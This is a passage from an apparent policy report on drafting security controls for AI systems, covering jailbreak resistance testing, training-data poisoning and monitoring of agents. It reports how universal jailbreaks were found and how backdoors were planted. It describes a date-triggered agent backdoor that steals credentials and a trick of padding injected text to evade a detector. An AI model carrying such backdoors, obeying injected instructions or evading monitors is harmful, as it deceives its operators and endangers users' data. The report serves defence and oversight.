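The most detailed public evidence on screening comes from two Anthropic studies. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining school chemistry and forbids help with buying restricted chemicals. A language model then generated thousands of example conversations from the list, and the team trained two classifiers on them. One checks the user's prompt, and the other scores the answer after every token and cuts it off if the score gets too high.

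The team wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that work on most harmful requests in a subject. Building a weapon takes many steps, and someone without training needs reliable help with nearly all of them. If an attacker gets a detailed answer 60% of the time and a project has ten independent steps, his chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Real steps are not independent, and he may find some answers elsewhere, but a jailbreak that works on one question is still less useful to him than one that works on all of them.

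Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part and spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers, though nine reports answered more than six.

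The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. The team then built a more practical version for chemical weapons only. It blocked over 95% of a set of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and required 23.7% more computation. But the team tested this version only with automated attacks. A supplier that advertised "thousands of hours of testing" alongside "0.38% more refusals" would be combining results from two different systems.

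Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four later systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The first still used separate classifiers for prompts and answers. The second used one classifier that read the answer together with the prompt. The third added a classifier in front that used less compute and sent only suspicious conversations to the main one. The fourth used a probe as the first check, which is a simple calculation on numbers the protected model has already produced. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system combined the two scores.

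| System | Attack attempts | High-risk jailbreaks found | Universal jailbreaks found | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Single classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty programme | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | None | 0.050% | 3.5 |

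A high-risk jailbreak got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers, and a universal one got it to answer all eight.

The cost of screening has fallen sharply. If the first system cost about as much as the 2025 version, the newest adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model, so a provider would struggle to argue that it can't afford a screening requirement.

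The gain in security is less certain. The newest system had the lowest rate of high-risk jailbreaks per attempt, but that rate is based on a single success. If that system were no stronger than the first, chance alone would produce a result this good about 15% of the time. Anthropic also changed the bounty rules and half of the questions during testing.

Both studies found that faults outside the classifiers can undo the protection they provide. In 2025, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. An assessor should therefore test the complete product.

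### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models for their developers before and after release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

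AISI's experts looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two systems released six months apart. Finding one took ten minutes in the first system, because a publicly known method worked, and more than seven hours in the second, where they needed a new method.

Biology is among the best-defended subjects. According to a summary of *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, biological misuse took about five hours to unlock, while other harmful content took ten minutes. Models with published weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. AISI also found almost no link between a model's ability and its resistance to attack. Resistance depended on how much work the developer had put into the defences, so a buyer can't assume that a newer model is safer.

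Results from 2026 are mixed. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyber requests on GPT-5.5. OpenAI updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, by the security vendor Penligent, cites the GPT-5.6 system card as stating that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI says it reproduced and blocked the ones reported to it.

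Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) claims that AISI, the US government and others attacked the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. If this is true, Fable 5 is an exception to AISI's earlier record.

The research nonprofit FAR.AI measured an attacker's effort in dollars. It combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four models, and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the requests in a subject. According to FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost for those two above $14,200.

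GPT-5.6 withstood every attack in FAR.AI's test but failed every round of AISI's. These results are compatible because FAR.AI recombined known techniques, while AISI's experts could invent new ones, and OpenAI had fixed the reported jailbreaks before FAR.AI tested the released model.

### Effort as the requirement

A control writer could turn such tests into a requirement: "Testers shall find no universal jailbreak in [1,000] expert hours." A provider can meet this, and an assessor can check it from time records and test logs. Buyers can also compare two models if the same people attack both under the same rules.

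Developers favour a standard of this kind because blocking every jailbreak may be impossible. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST that, for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt gets past them. The proof does not show how to find that prompt or how long the search would take. Vassilev aims to make finding new jailbreaks require more resources than attackers have.

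In June 2026, the US government acted on a much stricter standard. Amazon researchers had got past some of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and the model then identified several software flaws and wrote code to exploit one. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it shut the model off for everyone. (A control writer should restrict access only by facts the provider is able to verify.)

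Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026), the company argued that if every isolated jailbreak led to a withdrawal, hardly anyone could release an advanced model. That is a fair argument against requiring zero jailbreaks, but it doesn't settle how many hours of attacker effort are enough. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer.

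An hours requirement also has weaknesses, starting with the choice of testers. Nobody in the bounty programme for Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage system found a universal jailbreak, but they report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Whether the system passed would therefore have depended on whom Anthropic hired.

A large total can also be made up of many short individual efforts. The 4,720 hours in the 2025 study come to about 26 hours per active participant. In the later study, the four universal jailbreaks of the first system took an average of 27 hours, and the one against the single classifier took 100 hours.

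Even with good testers, the 3/n bound for tests without a success also applies to hours of work, if each hour has the same small chance of success. The newest Anthropic system withstood 1,736 hours, which is still consistent with one universal jailbreak per 580 hours, an amount of work sixty people could do in a weekend.

Like an attack success rate, the figure soon goes out of date. It also applies only to the version the testers attacked, which is why AISI could not vouch for the final safeguards on GPT-5.5.

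The most serious objection is that the requirement measures the work of finding a jailbreak, and most attackers don't have to find one. Somebody may spend 100 hours on a method and post it online, where thousands of people can copy it in minutes. AISI's ten-minute result came from a public method. FAR.AI adds that if one model refuses, an attacker can move to a weaker one, which no requirement on a single provider can prevent.

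AISI still sees value in making jailbreaks harder to find. Strong safeguards on the leading models can delay the point at which a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available, which gives governments and defenders time to prepare. It is therefore worth requiring that a jailbreak take hours of expert work, provided that the control also limits how long a known jailbreak keeps working.

### A deadline for closing a reported jailbreak

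A jailbreak control can set a deadline for fixing reported jailbreaks, much as NIST's rule does for installing updates. The assessor then compares the date of each report with the date of the fix. OpenAI already reproduces, mitigates and retests reported jailbreaks, so a control can add deadlines to work that providers already do.

Fable 5 gives some idea of how long a fix takes. Anthropic restored the model on 1 July, 19 days after shutting it off, with a new classifier for the reported technique. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests. Negotiations with the government probably caused part of the delay.

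Training and testing a classifier may take weeks, and a jailbreak can spread in a day. The control should therefore set two deadlines. The provider must contain the problem by the first, if necessary by refusing all requests on the subject or sending them to a weaker model, and must have a tested fix by the second. The clock should start when the report arrives, since a provider could otherwise gain time by being slow to confirm it.

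The control must also define when a reported jailbreak counts as closed. A filter that recognises only the exact wording in the report will miss variations, so the test should include them. The test should also rerun a set of harmless requests to check whether the fix causes too many refusals.

Deadlines for responding to a jailbreak should depend on its severity, but the industry has no common scale for rating severity. Anthropic says it is developing one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Until that scale exists, each control has to define which jailbreaks are urgent.

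### Two draft requirements

The first draft is for a shop that runs a public chatbot on a rented model. Brackets mark the values to agree.

"Before launch and after every model change, the shop shall test the chatbot with [200] publicly documented jailbreaks and [500] ordinary customer questions. The chatbot shall not go live if more than [2%] of the jailbreaks succeed or if it refuses more than [1%] of the questions. The shop shall keep the model provider's safeguards switched on and publish an address for reporting harmful answers. Within [two working days] of receiving a report that it can reproduce, the shop shall block the jailbreak or take the chatbot offline. Within [30 days], it shall test a permanent fix with the original jailbreak, [20] variations and the ordinary questions."

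The second is for the developer of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

1. "The developer shall screen every prompt and answer for [listed biological subjects]. Only organisations whose identity and purpose it has verified may use the model without this screening or train it further. The developer shall not publish the weights."
2. "Before release and every [six months], at least [ten] testers shall each spend at least [100] hours attacking the version on offer. The [assessor] shall choose them for their record of finding jailbreaks. The developer shall report their hours and every partial success."
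3. "If one method obtains answers to [six] of [eight] questions, with at least half the detail of the unprotected model, the developer shall not offer the model for these subjects until it has blocked the method and the testers have spent another [200] hours on the new version."
4. "Within [24 hours] of receiving a report of such a method that it can reproduce, the developer shall block the method or stop answering on these subjects. Within [14 days], an independent tester shall have tried to get past the permanent fix."
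5. "A person shall review any account with [five] blocked prompts on these subjects within [24 hours], and suspend it if the attempts appear deliberate."

The drafts differ mainly because the possible harms differ. A rude or foolish answer from a shop's chatbot embarrasses the shop, so testing with known jailbreaks is proportionate. Such a test is only a minimum, since it does not include an attacker who adapts. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) similarly describes its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which consists of defences that other developers already use, as a minimum. For biological weapons, a single successful jailbreak could be catastrophic, which justifies 1,000 hours of expert work and a faster response.

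The result also depends on which questions the assessor chooses. In the 2025 study, jailbreaks succeeded on the easiest of the ten questions in over 30 reports and on the hardest in four. The eight questions should be ones that a real attacker would need answered, and the developer should not know them in advance.

False refusals also call for different treatment. A shop loses little if its chatbot declines everything unrelated to its products. A vaccine researcher may need to ask exactly what a weapon maker would ask, so the second draft lets her get access by proving who she is. The draft treats further training as equally sensitive because customers can use it to remove a model's refusals. Help Net Security cites Stanford research in which such attacks got past the safeguards of Claude Haiku 72% of the time and those of GPT-4o 57% of the time.

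The shop can do little about the model's knowledge of biology. If the model it rents has dangerous knowledge, the second requirement has to apply to the developer, and the shop's contract should entitle it to see the test results and be told promptly about any unfixed jailbreak.

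## Data poisoning: keeping records and being able to recover

Data poisoning is harder to fix than a jailbreak, which a provider can block once someone reports it. Training on poisoned data changes the model's parameters, and deleting the data afterwards does not change them back. Since nobody can reliably keep bad data out, a control writer should require records of where the training data came from and a way to return to a model trained without the bad data.

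### Where bad data gets in

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish.

In fine-tuning, developers use a much smaller set of examples to teach the model how to behave. Outside contractors often supply these examples, and an attacker could get a job with one of the contractors. A company that adapts a bought model with its own records is also fine-tuning.

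Developers may then adjust the model using feedback, such as users' ratings or the results of its decisions. In its January outline for predictive AI, NIST (2026) gives the example of a hiring system that its operator updates after successful and unsuccessful interviews. If a candidate gets an interview by hiding instructions in his CV and then does well in it, that CV may become a training example of a good application.

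A retrieval store, a collection of documents that a model consults while it works, needs different controls. The accountancy firm's client files are one example. A malicious document there has no effect until the assistant reads it. It then acts as an indirect prompt injection, so the limits on the assistant's permissions apply. The firm can also delete the document, along with any copies in the search index and any notes the assistant has saved. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) studies attacks that persist in an agent's memory.

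ETSI defines data poisoning as an attack on training datasets, which leaves out retrieval stores. A catalog that uses this definition needs a separate requirement for them, such as "The organisation shall record who added each document and when, and shall be able to remove a document and everything copied from it within [one working day]."

### How few documents an attacker needs

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data, so larger models, which train on more data, would be harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute or the Alan Turing Institute.

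They pretrained 72 models in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Most of these documents opened with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They aimed to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only with a trigger. Here, the model would write gibberish after the trigger phrase.

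One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

A control that limits each outside source to a percentage of the data is therefore weak. In a set of 100 million documents, a limit of 0.1% would let one source supply 100,000 documents, 400 times as many as the attack needed. The limit should be an absolute amount of text rather than a number of documents because, as Anthropic points out, an attacker who is sure of getting one web page into the data can make that page longer.

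In the pretraining experiments, the team planted only mild behaviours: producing gibberish and, in a separate test, switching from English to German. They used fine-tuning to plant a more dangerous one, teaching Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. Here too, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

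The study does not show that 250 web pages could make a large commercial model write insecure code or stop refusing harmful requests. Anthropic notes that earlier research found such behaviours harder to plant, and that the pattern may not hold for models above 13 billion parameters. The team did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic safety training after pretraining. More training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

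An attacker must also get the text into the dataset, which Anthropic considers harder than writing enough of it. Even so, getting it in may not be very hard. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens.

### Why reading a sample fails

A control might require staff to inspect a random sample of the training data. Suppose 250 of 100 million documents are bad and the staff read 10,000. Each document they pick has a 0.00025% chance of being bad, so the chance that the sample contains at least one bad document is

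1 − (1 − 0.0000025)^10,000 ≈ 2.5%

In 39 of 40 such inspections, the staff would find nothing and approve a poisoned dataset. To have a 95% chance of including a bad document, they would have to read about 1.2 million documents. At a minute each, that is 20,000 hours, or roughly ten years of work for one person. They would also have to recognise the bad document when they saw it, which is harder when the poison is a subtle flaw in a code sample than when it is a string of random tokens.

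Software can screen all 100 million documents, and a control can reasonably require screening for known problems such as gibberish. But a filter finds only what its developers thought to look for. Souly and colleagues describe a 2025 attack by Bouaziz and colleagues that taught a model responses to particular prompts without including them in the training data.

Inspection is more useful for small datasets. A firm that fine-tunes a model on 2,000 records can have someone read all of them in a week.

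### Searching the finished model for backdoors

A developer can also look for signs of poisoning in the model itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, so the scanner first gets the model to repeat pieces of its training data. It then tests phrases from that text to see whether the model focuses on them unusually strongly and whether its output becomes unusually predictable. The scanner may not need to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor.

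According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed response, missing about one in eight, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner has more trouble with backdoors whose output varies, such as insecure code, and recommends combining it with other defences.

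A trigger can also be a theme with no fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner's first step on a model whose trigger was obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated without a prompt related to the backdoor.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models and assumed that the defender knows which behaviour to look for but not what triggers it. Their most successful method tried about 24,000 tokens one by one and ranked them by how often each produced the behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases. This overstates the method's success, because the researchers had put the real trigger on the list. If the trigger were a pair of tokens from that list, the defender would have 576 million pairs to try. Methods that searched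 for a trigger by optimising the prompt found only ordinary jailbreaks.

Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A poisoned coding model may have no trigger to find, since *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) notes that poisoning can work without an explicit one.

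A requirement to "scan the model for backdoors" therefore has the same weakness as a requirement to run an injection detector. A better requirement would have the developer plant [20] backdoors of [four] kinds in copies of its own model, then report how many the scanner finds and how often it raises false alarms on clean copies.

Even when a developer finds a backdoor, removing it can damage the model. Hughes and colleagues tried pruning, or deleting parts of the model. When they removed half of one type of component, the success rate of a backdoor that disabled refusals fell from about 21% to 10%, but the model's score on a general knowledge test also fell by about a quarter. After they pruned 90% of the model, a backdoor that made answers negative worked more often than before, and the knowledge score fell to the level of guessing.

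The method in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) works only if the defender already knows the trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) and *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) explore ways to remove unknown backdoors too. Until such methods are reliable, the safest remedy is to retrain the model without the bad data, which requires the developer to know which data was bad.

### What ETSI and NIST say about training data

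ETSI's provision 5.2.4-2 states that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". It therefore requires them to document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it. Provision 5.2.4-2.1 recommends recording at least the source, such as the web address, and the date and time of collection.

Suppose a website announces in June that an attacker altered its pages between 3 and 9 January. A developer that copied the site on 5 January may have a poisoned model, while one that copied it in December does not, but neither can tell unless it recorded when it made the copy. A control based on ETSI's text should make recording that date compulsory.

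Provision 5.2.4-2 also covers only public data. For fine-tuning examples and feedback, ETSI merely recommends documenting the sources. The provision doesn't mention keeping a copy of the data, although the original page may have changed or disappeared by the time someone reports the attack. Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, since the attacker has to choose his documents first and the defender can inspect them afterwards, but a developer that hasn't kept its data loses this advantage.

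NIST's outline gives more attention to who can reach the data. It contains 11 worked examples of controls from SP 800-53, and these five bear most directly on training data:

| Control | What the outline adds |
|---|---|
| AC-6, Least Privilege | Consider giving each training process its own identity and access to specific datasets only |
| CM-2, Baseline Configuration | Include data, training processes and model settings in the recorded configuration |
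| CM-4, Impact Analyses | Examine how changes to the data pipeline could affect the model's behaviour |
| SA-15(1), Quality Metrics | Metrics can include how far the organisation trusts the training data; a model should meet the metrics before deployment |
| SI-4(2), Automated Tools and Mechanisms for Real-Time Analysis | Track interactions with all datasets and identify poisoning attempts |

SR-4, Provenance, is the closest match to ETSI's provision. NIST lists it only as a candidate for the overlay and gives no guidance on applying it to AI. The same is true of SI-7 (software and information integrity), SI-10(5) (restricting inputs to trusted sources), and CM-3 and CM-5 (controlling changes).

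The table adds text only to the controls' discussions, which are not binding. The wording for SI-4(2) is also too optimistic because it describes automated tools as identifying poisoning attempts without mentioning how many they miss. An organisation using this outline could restrict access to its data and still have no duty to record where the data came from.

### Five requirements for a developer

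Suppose the supplier of the recruiter's CV scorer fine-tunes a language model on past applications and updates it every month with interview results. A catalog could require the following, with brackets for the values to agree:

1. **Provenance:** "For every training record, the developer shall keep a copy, its source, the date and time of collection, and a list of the model versions trained on it."
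2. **Access:** "Only [three] named employees and the training program's own account may add or change training records. A second employee shall approve each change. No outside source may supply more than [20 pages] of text that nobody has read."
3. **Hashes:** "The developer shall calculate a hash of each dataset and model file when it approves them, and store the hashes where people who can edit those files cannot change them. Training shall not start if a dataset's hash does not match. The developer shall publish the hashes of all model files it distributes."
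4. **Known good version:** "The developer shall keep every model version from the last [two years] and be able to return any of them to service within [one working day]."
5. **Retraining decision:** "Within [five working days] of a credible report of poisoned training data, [a named executive] shall decide in writing whether to withdraw the model, restore an earlier version, retrain without the suspect data or keep the model in service. The developer shall send the decision and the reasons to affected customers."

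A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file will almost certainly change the code.

| Requirement | How an assessor can test it | What it achieves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Trace [50] records to their sources; name one source and ask which model versions used it | The developer can find out whether a reported attack reached its models | Whether any record is malicious |
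| Access | Try to add a record from an unlisted account; compare changes with approvals | People without permission cannot alter the dataset directly | Data that was bad on arrival, and reviewers who miss it |
| Hashes | Change one character in a test copy and try to start training | The developer can detect changes made after approval | Whether the approved data was harmless |
| Known good version | Choose an old version and watch the staff restore it | The developer can quickly stop using a poisoned version | Whether the older version is clean |
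| Retraining decision | Report a fictional poisoned source as an exercise | Someone with authority has to respond | Whether the decision is right |

A matching hash proves that data is unchanged, but the data may still be harmful. If a dataset already contains 250 poisoned documents when the developer approves it, the hash will still match with those documents in it. ETSI requires developers to release hashes for the model components they share. Customers can use these hashes to detect a tampered download, but not a model that was poisoned during training.

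A developer also can't show that an older version is "known good", because it may contain poison that nobody has found. Suppose malicious records entered the CV scorer's data in February and the supplier discovers them in July. Every version since February is suspect. If the supplier keeps only the last three, it has nothing safe to restore, so the control should set a retention period longer than an attack is likely to stay hidden. ETSI only recommends that operators be able to restore a known good state.

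The supplier can probably retrain its CV scorer quickly, since it only has to repeat the fine-tuning. The developer of a large base model would have to repeat months of expensive pretraining, and may prefer to train the existing model further on clean data. In that case, the control should require the developer to publish the backdoor's success rate before and after the repair, measured with the known trigger and [20] variations of it.

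### What a buyer can require

None of the five requirements helps the CV scorer's supplier if the language model it started from was already poisoned. The supplier's options then depend partly on whether it rents or downloads the model.

| The buyer wants to | Model on the provider's servers | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the files are unchanged | No, because the buyer has no files | Yes, if the developer publishes hashes |
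| Scan the model for backdoors | No; it can ask the provider for results | Yes |
| Return to an earlier version | Only while the provider offers it | Yes, if the buyer kept a copy |
| Hear about poisoned training data | Yes, if the contract requires notice | Perhaps not, since there may be no contract |
| Retrain the model from the beginning | No | Only with the training data and enough computing power |

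A contract for a rented model can require the provider to keep records of its data sources, report any poisoning within [five working days] of discovering it, share the results of backdoor scans and keep the previous model version available for [six months]. ETSI requires buyers to carry out due diligence on outside providers and to rerun evaluations on any released model they plan to use.

Those evaluations will catch a badly damaged model but are likely to miss a backdoor. In the tests by Hughes and colleagues, the backdoored models' average scores on four standard benchmarks stayed within roughly 2.5% of the clean versions' scores. Scores on a truthfulness test moved by up to 10%, but a buyer would need a clean version of the same model to notice the change.

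Anyone who downloads a model should also scan the files for ordinary malware. Microsoft warns that an attacker can hide code in a model file so that the code runs as soon as someone loads the file. Existing security tools can look for such code, but they do not examine what the model has learned.

A buyer cannot usefully require proof that a model is free of poisoning, because no developer has a test that could provide it. A supplier might still sign a clause promising that the model is clean. The clause could help the buyer claim compensation after an attack, but an assessor should not count it as evidence.

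The buyer controls what the model is allowed to do. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that behaves normally until the system date is in 2026, then also sends the user's credentials to an attacker. A buyer who tested this agent in 2025 would have seen nothing wrong. If ordinary code keeps the agent away from credentials or blocks connections to unapproved servers, the theft fails even though the backdoor is still there.

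## Writing a monitoring requirement

A monitoring requirement obliges an organisation to record what its system does, look for signs of an attack and respond to them. If an agent tries to send credentials to an unknown server, its buyer will want to know even if ordinary code blocked the connection, because the attempt may be the only sign that the model is poisoned or that an email has manipulated it.

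Monitoring can shorten an attack that takes time. A jailbreaker who needs weeks of help gets much less of it if the provider closes his account on the second day. Logs also help investigators after an attack. If a client file leaks from the accountancy firm, the firm needs to know which email carried the hidden text, what else the assistant opened, and which clients to warn. Monitoring may also reveal an attack before it succeeds. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so failed tool calls and API calls (requests from one program to another) could show the early stages of an attack.

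Monitoring can't replace limits on what the system may do. An assistant with permission to send files can send one in a second, and an employee who reads the alert ten minutes later can't get the file back. Similarly, a provider can't take back an answer that a jailbreaker has read. An attacker may also practise on his own copy of the product, and then the victim's logs contain only the finished attack.

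### What to record

In provision 5.4.2-1, ETSI requires operators to log "system and user actions" but does not list those actions. OWASP is more specific about agents, and suggests recording for each tool call the tool, its arguments and target, the account that made the call, whether a person approved it, and a number that links the call to the other steps of the task. The log should also include refused and failed calls. The accountancy firm should also record the source of each text its assistant reads, or it may never find the email that caused a bad action.

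OWASP also suggests logging the agent's written reasoning where available, but warns that this reasoning is only another output of the model and may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Investigators should rely mainly on what the agent read and did.

ETSI provision 5.4.2-1 requires logs to support compliance, incident investigations and vulnerability fixes. Only 5.4.2-2 covers detecting attacks, and it recommends but does not require that operators analyse their logs for anomalies and security breaches. Monitoring the model's internal states (5.4.2-3) and its performance over time (5.4.2-4) are also recommendations. An operator can therefore pass without anyone reading the logs, so a pass means only that investigators will have logs to examine if an attack is discovered by other means.

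ETSI does require a tested plan for managing incidents, in 5.2.2-5. But the operator can't start the plan until somebody notices an incident.

### How much text to keep, and for how long

David C advises logging enough to identify suspicious activity, "potentially including full input and output of the LLM". ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) instead advises a chatbot operator to log times, session numbers and response times, but to avoid logging full prompts or answers unless the operator anonymises them or needs them for troubleshooting.

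Both have good reasons. With ETSI's minimal log, the accountancy firm could see that its assistant was busy at 10:05, but not the instructions in the email it had just read. A full log would soon contain a second copy of the clients' files, including the payroll, in a place that an attacker might reach more easily.

As a partial compromise, OWASP suggests recording a hash or summary of a tool call's arguments. A hash can confirm that the assistant sent a particular file the firm already has, but it can't show what was in a message that nobody kept.

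Retention causes a similar conflict, because automatic deletion helps with privacy but can destroy evidence. OWASP therefore recommends suspending deletion for records that an investigation needs. ETSI gives examples of keeping chatbot metadata for one year and a fraud detection system's logs for as long as financial regulations require. It also tells operators to avoid logging personal data unless strictly necessary, and to comply with privacy laws such as the UK GDPR.

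A control writer can resolve much of this by setting separate retention periods. The firm might keep the record of actions for a year and the full text for 30 days, in encrypted storage that an investigator may open only for a specific alert. It would keep text connected to an alert until it closes the case. If the firm discovers an attack six weeks after it happened, however, it will already have deleted any full text not connected to an alert. A data protection lawyer should check the periods, because a security catalog cannot override the law.

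### What counts as suspicious

RAND lists a control that reads "Continuously monitor for unusual inputs or outputs indicating security issues during model operation". An organisation could satisfy it with almost any definition of "unusual".

Some signals are easy to define. The accountancy firm's code blocks the assistant from sending data once it has read outside text, so each blocked attempt can raise an alert. Some alerts will be false alarms, as when an employee forgets the rule and asks the assistant to send a reply. Other attacks, such as one that only distorts a summary, don't trigger the block. To find those, the firm needs a detector, used this time to raise alerts instead of to filter text, and it will also flag harmless work.

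Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which ten are attacks. Its detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests:

- true alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- false alerts: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alert in 1,100 is real. At five minutes each, the alerts would take more than 830 hours a day to read, which is full-time work for over a hundred people. If the false-alarm rate were 0.01%, there would be about 110 alerts a day, including the same nine true ones, and one person could read them all in a long day.

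More generally, if a share p of requests are attacks, and the detector flags a share d of attacks and a share f of harmless requests, the share of alerts that are real is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

When attacks are this rare, the false-alarm rate f matters far more than the detection rate d. For half the alerts to be real, f would have to be about nine in a million.

### Measured detection rates

Published detectors fall far short of that. *StepShield* (2026) tested monitors for agents that misbehave. Its best monitor, a language model acting as judge, caught 95.4% of the bad runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. The paper calculates that 60% of its alerts would be real "even at realistic base rates", but it assumes that 8.1% of runs are bad. If ten runs in a million were attacks, about one alert in 5,900 would be real.

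Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined records of agents' tool calls and tested several detectors of their own. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a prompt Meta released for having a language model check whether the agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) tested detectors that look for injections in text. Set to flag 1% of harmless texts, each detector caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of the attacks.

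The table applies some of these rates to a million sessions or texts that include ten attacks.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless items flagged | True alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge (*StepShield*) | 95.4% | 5.6% | 9.5 | 56,000 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5, on AgentDojo (Abbasi and colleagues) | 88.3% | 3.8% | 8.8 | 38,000 |
| The same monitor on AgentDrift, another benchmark | 87.4% | 31.3% | 8.7 | 313,000 |
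| Detector trained on sequences of tool calls (Abbasi and colleagues) | 68.2% | 4.5% | 6.8 | 45,000 |
| Best text detector at this setting (*From Detection to Decision*) | 12.5% | 1% | 1.3 | 10,000 |

All these rates come from benchmarks, and the rates on a company's own traffic could be quite different. AlignmentCheck flagged eight times as many harmless sessions on AgentDrift as on AgentDojo, partly because AgentDrift includes harmless sessions that are hard to tell from attacks. Another detector, which read the full text of each session, was nearly perfect on AgentDrift. When Abbasi and colleagues moved it to AgentDojo without changing its settings, it flagged nothing, apparently because it had learned how AgentDrift's creators generated their data.

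Attackers can exploit such shortcuts. The tool-sequence detector relied partly on the length of the text that tools returned. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to each injected text, the detector missed every attack it had previously caught. They did not test whether the longer texts would still deceive an agent.

*LLMail-Inject* (2025) ran four injection detectors on 1,000 real emails from Enron. Three of them wrongly flagged between 4% and 5.7% of the emails, and the fourth flagged none. By the 3/n rule, the fourth could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 false alarms per million emails. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, a tester would need about 30,000 harmless emails without a single false alarm.

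### From an alert budget to a requirement

A control writer should start with the number of alerts the staff can read in a day. The requirement can then state what share of attacks the detector must catch without exceeding that number. A detector could meet a requirement just to "detect 90% of attacks" whether it produces 100 false alerts a day or 10,000.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports results this way for general intrusion detection. Its system, which used Google's Gemini for the final stage, flagged 61% of attacks at 5.8 false alarms a day in three test environments, and 57% in three new ones. A manager can tell from those figures how much work the system would create and what share of attacks it would miss.

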